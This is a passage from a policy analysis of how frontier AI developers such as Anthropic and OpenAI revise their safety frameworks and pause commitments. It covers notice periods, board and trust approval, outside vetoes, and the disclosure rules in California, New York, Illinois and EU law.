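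By that comparison, a 30-day notice period causes a delay at most about 70% as long as one that a leading developer judged acceptable. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose when to take its six weeks, while a notice period might fall at the worst possible moment. But a notice period delays a release only when the developer needs a weaker rule for that model and didn't foresee the need a month ahead. Of Anthropic's eight revisions, only version 2.2 clearly meets those conditions.

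A strict notice rule may also lead a developer to loosen its rules early, in case it needs looser ones later. This is a smaller problem than quiet reinterpretation, because outsiders can see the change and ask why the developer expects to need it.

For most developers, 30 days' notice before weakening a commitment is a sensible starting point, even if the law sets a shorter deadline for publication. A developer should be able to ask for a shorter notice period if it can show that waiting would cause serious harm, but someone other than the executives who want the release should decide.

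## Who signs off on a change

A notice period lets people object to a weaker rule, but the rule still takes effect unless someone has the power to refuse it. This power could belong to the executives, the board, a board safety committee, an independent trust, an outside reviewer or a regulator. Approvers further from management usually have less to lose from a delay, but they also know less. An executive at the invented developer would know exactly why the security work was late in March, but would also have to explain a pause to investors. A regulator would care little about the competitor's launch in June, but would depend on the company for almost everything it knew about the model.

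A drafter should ask who appoints each approver, what information the approver sees, whether it can block a change, and whether its vote is made public. A board that reads a two-page summary and votes in private may add little to the executives' decision. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to need consent from anyone beyond its executives and directors to weaken its framework.

### Anthropic's board and the trust

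Under version 3.4 of the RSP, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The board can therefore approve a change that every trustee opposes. Anthropic doesn't specify how much notice the trust gets, which documents it sees, or whether the board must answer its objections, so a phone call the evening before the vote might count as consultation.

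The executives also control which proposed changes reach the board. The policy gives the trust no right to propose a change, so a trustee who thought a threshold was too high would have to persuade the CEO and the RSO to propose a lower one, or find a director willing to press them.

Other parts of Anthropic's RSP require the trust's consent, both for Risk Reports that rely heavily on risks posed by rivals and for the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic only has to consult the board about reviewers. For revisions to the RSP, these roles are reversed, and the board decides after consulting the trust. Because the trust's consent powers exist only in the RSP, the board could remove them in the same way.

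The trust's power to elect directors is better protected, because it comes from the company's certificate of incorporation. The LessWrong user loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic can convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders agree.

### What the power to elect directors adds

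Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a planned stock-market listing, states that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. This gives directors a reason to take the trust's advice on the RSP seriously, since they could lose their seats for ignoring it.

This is still much weaker than a veto. Suppose the invented developer had Anthropic's rules. In March, its executives propose a higher biological threshold, the trust objects, the board approves the change anyway, and training resumes. The trust can then replace the directors it chose, and the new board can restore the old threshold, but the model may be finished by then. The trust would also have to dismiss those directors over a single vote, even though they might otherwise be good at the job.

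The trust also cannot simply tell its directors how to vote. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director who weighed these interests and concluded that a pause would do more harm than good could properly vote for a change that the trust opposed.

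*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) reports that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust can advise on a revision to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) beforehand and change the board afterwards.

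### How much of a check the trust is

A trust that can choose most directors has to use that power, and this one has been slow to. An early criticism was that it had elected only one director when it could have elected three of the five. By loops' count, the board had seven seats in October 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, and holders of preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats but had left one empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

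The empty seat matters because it makes a tie possible, and the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the three directors elected by the trust had voted against weakening the RSP and the other three had voted for it, the chief executive could have decided the result on a change he had proposed himself. It is unclear whether proposing a change to the RSP would count as a conflict. The trust could have prevented such a tie by filling the seat.

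Outsiders also can't read the rules that govern the trust. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but loops points out that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, or a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose. The trust agreement presumably also lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

The listing will give the founders more power over the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The seven co-founders will together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of those directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz claims that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Under Anthropic's prospectus, employees get a class of stock that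 votes on limited matters, which may be how such an override would work. It is not clear that those matters would include a dispute over the RSP.

His second point matters more for revisions. A reviewer of a new threshold for automated research has to notice that a changed baseline makes the threshold harder to reach. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Even an expert trustee would need technical staff or outside advisers to check a revision in detail, and the trust's regular briefings come from the company that wants the change.

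Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to hold seats that the trust fills. The RSP gives this committee no role in revisions. Requiring it to vote first would make sense, since neither member works for Anthropic and a two-person committee can spend more time on a draft than a full board. But the board could still ignore the committee's vote if it were only a recommendation.

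### How Anthropic approved version 3.0

The rule in force in February 2026 required Anthropic's board to approve the rewrite after consulting the trust. According to thezvi, the board approved it, but Anthropic has apparently not published the date or result of the vote, or whether the trustees supported the change. Anthropic doesn't report a board vote for any version on its public log.

The trust had probably not yet elected a majority of the board when version 3.0 took effect. Narasimhan joined seven weeks later, on 14 April. Judging by the directors that loops lists, the trust would have chosen at most three of the six serving in February: Kreps, Reed Hastings and perhaps Liddell. If the same tie-break rule applied, the rewrite could have passed without a vote from any of them, though nothing suggests that it did. They may all have voted for it, and the trust may have advised them to.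 Outsiders can't tell from the published record whether the company's independent check worked, failed or agreed with management.

A drafter can easily fix this by requiring the developer to publish the number of votes for and against a change, along with the written advice of any body it had to consult. That body should also be free to publish its advice itself. Anthropic already lets the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish concerns about the company's conduct during the review, as long as they protect confidential information, but the RSP gives the trustees no similar right.

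### OpenAI's committees and the attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out much the same process for revising the framework as for making decisions about a model. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require information and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

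OpenAI's advisory group therefore has to see a revision but can't block it. The board could block one, but a revision takes effect if the board does nothing, because the framework doesn't require its approval. This is a weaker rule than Anthropic's, under which a revision fails unless the board acts.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted several conditions. The foundation chooses and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation's board, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if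 OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's.

The committee's power to halt a release partly protects against a bad revision. If OpenAI's leadership raised a threshold so that a model fell below it, the committee could still stop that model's release. But it would have to act each time, against a release that complied with the published rules. Because the power concerns releases, it is less clearly useful if leadership weakens a promise to pause training.

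The attorneys general did not gain a right to approve the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promised advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance, but a new cybersecurity threshold probably wouldn't count. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI took away the committee's powers, because those powers were among the conditions of the agreement. The boards of the foundation and the company shared many members at the time of the agreement, so the two were less separate than they appear on the organisational chart.

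### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named internal councils to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. It is unclear whether these councils, or anyone else, must approve changes to the framework itself. Meta's 2025 framework left decisions about releasing models to senior leaders. Neither Meta nor xAI is known to require approval from anyone outside management before weakening its framework.

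The table lists the bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly in order of their distance from management.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Can it block a revision? | Is its decision public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CEO and RSO | The board chooses the CEO; the RSO is a designated member of staff | Everything the company knows | Yes, by not proposing it | Only through the new text |
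| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Proposed changes and test results | No, it recommends | Not routinely |
| Anthropic's board | The trust chooses a majority; shareholders choose the rest | Every proposed revision | Yes | No vote count |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Presumably the board | Not disclosed | No known power | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Whatever it requires from management | Not by itself, though the board can reverse a decision | Not routinely |
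| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Regular briefings and Risk Reports | No | No |
| Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Nearly unredacted reports | No | Anthropic asks them to publish their comments |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Voters in each state | Notice of significant governance changes at OpenAI | No general power | Published the conditions of October 2025 |

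### Requiring more votes

The simplest way to make a pause commitment harder to weaken is to require more board votes. The effect depends on who holds the seats. Suppose a board had Anthropic's October 2026 structure, and all three directors not elected by the trust supported weakening the commitment. The table shows how many trust-elected directors would also have to agree.

| Rule for approving a weakening | All seven seats filled | One trust seat vacant |
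|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, with the CEO breaking ties | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Two-thirds of sitting directors | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Two-thirds of all seats, counting vacancies as votes against | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Majority of the board and of the trust's directors | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

A two-thirds rule adds only one vote to the number required when the board is full. A rule that requires most of the independent directors to agree is a stronger check, but a vacancy still lowers the number of trust directors the executives need from three to two. Only the rule that counts vacancies as votes against keeps that number the same, so that executives gain nothing from an empty trust seat.

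Executives who propose weakening a commitment should not vote on the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive proposes changes to the RSP and votes on them as a director, and the president chairs the board. Financial Express reports that they held about 245 million and 241 million shares, respectively, at the end of September. They may believe that a weaker rule is better for the world, but they would also lose more than most people from a long delay. Executives can still present the case for a change and answer questions.

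Requiring a supermajority vote won't help if the whole board sees the issue the same way. Directors hear mainly from management, meet the same investors, and answer for the company's survival. Drafters should consider requiring consent from someone outside the board to change the few promises in a framework's fixed core.

### An outside veto for weakenings

A veto that covers only changes that weaken the commitment can't block improvements. The developer could fix a typo or lower a threshold through its ordinary approval process, but would need outside consent to raise that threshold. Whoever classifies a change would decide whether the veto applies, so the veto-holder should be able to challenge the classification.

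A veto can be better targeted than other kinds of friction. A waiting period adds the same burden to a revision whether the old rule was sensible or mistaken. A well-informed veto-holder could refuse a change when the harm a pause would prevent is larger than the developer's loss from the delay, and allow it when the loss is larger. Nobody can measure either very precisely, but someone without shares in the company has less reason to underestimate the harm.

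At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is the obvious candidate to approve changes that weaken a pause commitment. The company already needs the trust's consent for some decisions, so requiring it for these changes would take only one more clause. Repealing that clause would also have to require the trust's consent, because otherwise the board could repeal it after only consulting the trust and then weaken any commitment it liked.

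An outside organisation would be more independent of management but harder to find. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist even for public review of its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, since that would show demand for their services. An organisation with a veto would need to do more than a reviewer does, because it would have to understand unreleased models, protect secrets and take responsibility for a decision that might delay a developer by months.

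An outside body with a veto could also be wrong. If one had held a veto over version 3.0, it might have kept Anthropic to security targets that Karnofsky thought the company could not meet in time without pausing. Or it might have asked for a narrower change, such as a later security deadline with the rest of the pause rule left in place. The second outcome would have been useful, but a veto-holder can achieve it only if allowed to approve part of a proposal and refuse the rest.

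The drafter must also decide what happens if the veto-holder does nothing. If silence counts as approval, a developer can get a change through by sending a long document at a busy time, but counting silence as refusal lets the veto-holder avoid a difficult decision. For changes that weaken the commitment, refusal is the safer default, provided the veto-holder has a 30-day deadline, must give written reasons, and names a substitute in case it can't act. A developer facing a real emergency could use a separate exception that expires unless the veto-holder renews it.

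A veto over changes to a framework's text may encourage a developer to reinterpret the text instead, or to promise less in the first version. The veto should therefore also cover interpretations that remove a required pause. It does little to prevent weak initial promises, which is another reason to reserve it for a few promises that a company is already prepared to keep.

### How bonds protect their core terms

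Company bonds have a similar problem, because the issuer makes promises that may last for decades and some will need changing. The bond contract, called an indenture, usually lets the issuer correct ambiguities without asking the bondholders. It also lets the holders of a majority of the bonds, by value, waive many of the other promises, such as limits on further borrowing.

US law sets a stricter rule for the most important promise, payment. Under section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a bondholder must generally consent before anyone can impair their right to receive principal and interest when due. As an exception, an indenture may allow holders of 75% of the bonds to postpone interest payments for up to three years.

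The rules for changing a bond's terms come close to the structure that suits a pause commitment, in which the core is fixed and the rest can change. The issuer can clean up the wording alone, but it needs a bondholder vote to loosen ordinary promises and can't change the central promise against a holder's will. The law also excludes bonds owned by the issuer or companies it controls from certain votes, including the vote on postponing interest. A pause framework can likewise exclude executives from votes on their own proposals.

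Bondholders are easier to consult than the public because each has a contract, a known sum at stake and a right to sue. The people a pause is meant to protect have none of these, and asking every one of them would make revision impossible. A trust or an outside body has to consent on their behalf, so how that body is appointed and how independent it is matter a great deal.

The bond rule also doesn't stop a company from making a promise nearly worthless without changing its terms, a problem familiar from the disputes over reinterpretation. In the Marblegate case of 2017, a for-profit education company restructured its debts by moving its assets to a new subsidiary. Bondholders who refused the deal kept their legal right to payment, but from a company with almost nothing left. A federal appeals court held that this didn't violate section 316(b), because the company had not changed the core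 payment terms. A veto limited to the text of a pause commitment could fail in the same way if the developer left the promise unchanged but replaced the test that triggers it.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors

Two initiatives from September 2026 might put more outsiders inside AI companies. Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as confirming that the company will host evaluators on its own but will wait for the rest of the industry before taking the other steps in Amodei's plan to pace AI development. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

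Neither initiative is known to give outsiders a vote on revisions. Evaluators examine models, and auditors check whether controls work. If a developer weakened its framework and then complied with the new text, an auditor who checked only compliance could find nothing wrong.

An embedded evaluator and an auditor could still make a veto more effective. The evaluator at the hypothetical developer would know in March that the model had reached the biological threshold, and could tell the veto-holder whether the executives had seen that result before they proposed raising the threshold. The auditor could check the revision procedure along with the other controls, and report as a breach any weakening that took effect without the required consent.

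## What the law requires when a framework changes

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now regulate how developers revise their safety frameworks. The state rules mostly require disclosure. Under them, a developer may delete a pause commitment if it publishes the new text and a reason within 30 days, and those 30 days can begin after the change has taken effect. The European rules set a shorter deadline and may limit the change itself, but the new text goes to a regulator rather than the public.

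### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

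SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require a redline, a changelog or a copy of the old edition.

The 30 days presumably start when the developer makes the change, so the developer can publish the change after it takes effect instead of giving notice beforehand. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have waited until 22 days after it launched Claude Opus 4 to publish its narrower rule on insiders.

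Releasing a new model would have revealed some of this earlier. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, and of the other steps it took to fulfil its framework, by the day it releases a new model. But a developer that drops a promise to pause training might not release the model for months, and it doesn't have to publish these summaries until then.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or doesn't comply with its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, or its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. OpenAI's 2025 changelog didn't mention that the company had dropped a testing requirement. A similar omission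 now might raise the question of whether the changelog was misleading, though OpenAI could answer that it had only promised a list of key changes.

Each framework must also describe how the developer revisits and updates it. The developer must by law follow its framework, including this revision clause. If a developer promised to give 30 days' notice of any weakening, or to get an independent trust's consent, and then didn't, the state could fine it. A drafter can therefore give a voluntary procedure legal force without new legislation. The procedure should also apply to removing the revision clause itself.

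### What counts as a material modification

As DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, SB 53 does not define "material modification". Its definition of a frontier model also uses "material modifications", but there the phrase refers to further training of a model, so it does not clarify which changes to a document are material.

Lawyers generally call a fact material if it would matter to a reasonable person making a decision. Deleting a pause commitment is clearly material. Anthropic's footnote on insiders is harder to classify. The company could have argued that few employees could steal the weights, so the change hardly affected catastrophic risk. A critic could have replied that the change altered which thefts the company's security had to withstand.

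These arguments use two different tests, whether the change alters what the developer must do and whether it alters the risk. The risk test depends on the developer's own estimate, so the developer could call an awkward change immaterial. The duties test is easier for outsiders to apply because they can compare the two texts. Until a court chooses between them, a developer would be wise to publish every change that isn't purely clerical. Publishing a revised footnote takes almost no effort, while wrongly treating a change as immaterial could cost up to $1 million. The rule isn't limited to changes that loosen a framework, so a change that strengthens one can also be material.

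The publication rule probably doesn't cover reinterpretation, since a developer that reads the same words differently has not modified its framework. OpenAI therefore would not have needed to justify its reading of "in conjunction with" under that rule. But if the reading was wrong, OpenAI may have failed to comply with its framework, which is a separate violation. A court could settle what the framework required, but only if the attorney general sued, and probably long after the model was on sale.

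The law is less clear about replacing a test. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a written internal test procedure arguably fits that definition. A developer would answer that it must publish only a description of its approach. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it redacted a threshold's exact value, readers might learn that the threshold had changed but not by how much.

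### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an amended version of the state's frontier AI law in March 2026 that follows California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on yearly review and material modifications match California's almost word for word, and it doesn't define "material modification" either. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

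A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may be the difference that matters most for revisions. Large developers must file a statement with the office disclosing their identity, owners and contacts, and renew it if that information materially changes. Weakening a safety framework would therefore not trigger a renewal. However, the office may consider additional reporting and publication rules, including one that would require developers to send it their frameworks. It could plausibly use this power to ask for every revision with a redline, which would give New York a record of changes that doesn't depend on the companies' websites.

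Illinois passed the third of these laws, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026. It has the same 30-day rule and penalties as New York's act. Some of its duties begin in 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028.

From that date, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

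The Illinois audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the rule on material modifications, so the auditor has to examine changes to some extent. The auditor should check whether the developer published each material change on time and gave a justification. The auditor must also check whether the developer followed its framework, which means working out which edition applied on each date. Poor version records will make this difficult.

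The auditor can see the unredacted framework and other materials it reasonably needs, so it may discover that staff stopped following a rule before anyone changed it. It doesn't have to decide whether a change was wise or whether the stated reason was good. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, with redactions, and send that version to the state.

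### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). The Code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. It also explains that the European Commission could begin enforcing the duties in August 2026, a year after they took effect.

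A developer that signs the Code must describe in its framework how it will update the framework and how it decides that an update is "confirmed", or final. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog of how and why the framework changed. The developer must give the European AI Office, part of the Commission, unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it.

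These rules apply to any update, whether or not it is material. A one-footnote change such as Anthropic's in May 2025 would need a changelog entry and would reach the AI Office about a week later. But the five-day rule doesn't give the public the same access, and the AI Office receives the text only after the developer has confirmed it.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. A serious incident can provide such grounds. In each assessment, the developer must list every time it has not followed its framework since the previous assessment and give the reasons. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the RSP.

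The Code also requires a developer to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, which resembles a freeze before release. This deadline appears in the rules for creating a framework, but the rules for updating one don't repeat it. If the deadline did apply to updates, a change eight days before a launch would come too late.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
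|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 under the AI Act; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Regular review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, plus an outside audit | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern |
| Changes covered | Material modifications | Material modifications | Material modifications | All updates |
| What the developer must provide | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | Unredacted text, changelog with reasons, version number and date |
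| Recipient | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after confirmation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Deleting a pause commitment

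Suppose the invented developer reaches its biological threshold in March 2028, when all four sets of rules apply. It has signed the European Code, and its pause commitment is in the framework it uses to comply with the law. On Monday 6 March, its board deletes the commitment, and training resumes that afternoon. The company publishes the new text 30 days later, on 5 April, and explains that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead.

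A developer that drops its promise to pause, publishes the change on time and gives a reason has probably broken no law in California. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but it does not require a promise to pause. The result is the same in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois auditor could properly report that the developer had complied.

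For those 30 days, people reading the company's website saw a promise that no longer applied. A lawyer for the state could argue that the published framework is the one a developer must follow, so the old rule bound the company until 5 April. This argument has some support, because the same sentence requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it. But the 30-day rule seems to assume that a company can change its framework before publishing the change. No court is known to have ruled on this.

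Small changes to the facts would put the company in breach. If training had resumed on Friday 3 March, before the board met, the company would have violated its own framework. Each of the three states could then seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If a spokesperson had told a reporter on 20 March that the company always pauses at its thresholds, that would have been a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If its revision clause had promised advance notice, the unannounced change would have been a violation. Any case would depend on internal records of who decided what and when. Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report suspected violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

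The European deadline comes much sooner. The company had to give the AI Office the new text by Monday 13 March, so if it told nobody until April, it broke the Code. Even if it met the deadline, it might not be allowed to resume training. Under the Code, a signatory must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The Code's measure on whether to proceed still applies after a company deletes its own pause commitment, so the company would have to argue that the risk was acceptable even though its security work was unfinished. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them, and its framework must be at least state of the art.

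Gallagher lists the lack of any barrier to weakening commitments among the main gaps in current law. She also reports Dean Ball's defence of the American approach. He argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to write good ones. This supports letting developers choose the content of their frameworks, but it gives little support for letting them publish a weaker rule a month after they start using it, since a legislature needs no technical knowledge to require developers to publish a change before it takes effect.

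SB 53's penalties are also small. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A $1 million fine would add little to the cost of revising a commitment, compared with what a long pause would cost. The total for a long breach could be larger, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million.

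### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

In the worked case, the pause commitment is in the document the law covers, but at Anthropic it was not. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new requirements and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy.

The Midas Project objects that this applies the law to the weaker document. According to Gallagher, the Frontier Compliance Framework is much thinner than the RSP and defines risk tiers without requiring any binding safeguards for them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was designed to be easy to comply with. If she is right about the text, the Illinois audits will add little in Anthropic's case.

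Anthropic explains the separation in the RSP. It wants the policy to focus on the central measures for the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and says it will use other documents where legal requirements "exceed or differ from" what the RSP covers. By "catastrophic risk" it means dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, a much higher bar than 50 deaths.

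The explanation has some merit. SB 53 covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic dropped from the RSP in version 3.0. It also covers certain cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund note that the RSP never had a formal category for them. Anthropic therefore could not have complied by submitting the RSP alone. But the law's wider coverage doesn't explain why the compliance framework should contain fewer promises about the risks that both documents cover. Anthropic could have stated in the framework that the RSP's commitments were part of it.

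The law gives developers a reason to leave promises out of the framework it requires. A state can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but not for omitting one, provided the framework covers the required topics. Lawyers will therefore advise putting as little as possible in it. One argument for keeping a separate policy is that a company that faced fines for every missed target might set only easy ones. The company can set harder targets in the separate policy, but outsiders can rely on that policy less.

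Having two documents made little difference to whether Anthropic could lawfully adopt version 3.0. It published the rewrite on the day it took effect and gave its reasons, which would have satisfied the 30-day rule even if the RSP had been its legal framework. But if the old RSP had been the legal framework for the preceding eight weeks, from 1 January 2026, California could have sought a fine if Anthropic had failed to pause when the text required it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic reached the point where a pause was required.

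A state might still try to treat the RSP as part of the legal framework, since the policy fits the statutory definition and Anthropic acknowledges that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". The ban on misleading statements applies more clearly to the RSP, because it covers what a developer says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic misdescribed its biological safeguards in the RSP, it could not escape the ban by calling the policy voluntary.

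OpenAI also has two documents, but it says that the two together set out its practices, which may make the documents harder to separate in court. Anyone who wants a pause commitment to have legal weight should check which document contains it. A drafter who has settled on a small fixed core should put it and the revision clause in the framework that the company designates for legal compliance.

### Consumer-protection law

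Habryka compared the RSP to a privacy policy, and American regulators have acted against companies that changed their privacy policies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that they might violate this ban if they loosened their data practices, for example by starting to train models on customers' data, and disclosed this only by quietly and retroactively changing their terms.

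The warning drew on older cases. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, maker of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, but it rented the information to marketers and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected to applying the new policy to data customers had provided under the old one.

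A safety framework fits this pattern only in part. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Some business customers may choose a supplier partly for its safety policy, so a company that kept advertising a pause commitment after dropping it would face real legal risk. A company that openly announces a weaker rule for future models faces much less, because customers can read the announcement and leave.

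The FTC could also call a practice unfair, but it would have to show that the practice caused consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh. Gateway's customers had already given up their data, whereas people who might be harmed by a dangerous model have usually given the developer nothing, may not be its customers, and cannot show an injury before something goes wrong. A promise to pause training is especially remote from any product they bought.

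The 2024 warning is therefore useful mainly against false or hidden changes. It was also only staff guidance. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, although it can order the company to stop. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over a revised safety framework.

### Enforcement and federal preemption

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but California's attorney general is not known to have sued any developer over its framework. The meaning of "material modification" therefore remains untested. Enforcement in New York and Illinois cannot clarify it until those states' laws apply.

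Federal law may displace the state rules before a court interprets them. The National Law Review noted that Hochul signed the original RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though the federal government can challenge the statute in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws but, as Gallagher points out, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. Congress is not known to have passed a preemption law by the start of December, and Illinois enacted its own AI law in the meantime.

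SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress followed the White House proposal, developers could stop publishing revisions in the United States unless their own policies or contracts required it. The European duties would still apply to developers that sell in Europe.

A federal law could also weaken the Illinois rule without preempting it. Illinois will let a developer comply with its act by meeting a designated federal standard. To qualify, the standard must require independent audits and be substantially equivalent on incident reporting and the handling of catastrophic risk. None of these conditions mentions revisions, so a developer might satisfy the Illinois act by meeting a federal standard that doesn't require it to publish changes to its framework. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports.

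The revision clause should state the publication duty in full, with its own deadline and its own definition of the changes it covers. A clause that only promises to publish changes "as required by law" will require nothing if the law is no longer in force.

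## Tracking revisions from outside

None of the three state laws requires developers to keep old editions online or mark what changed, and the changelog under the European Code goes to a regulator. Someone outside the company therefore has to save the old editions and compare them with the new ones. Several groups follow developers' safety policies, but most of them grade the current text. Only the Midas Project appears to track changes on an ongoing basis.

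### Who watches

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a website called Watchtower. Gallagher, writing for the group, describes it as a record of changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of those policies. The group raised the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1. In a separate report, The Midas Project (2025) assessed whether the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had kept them.

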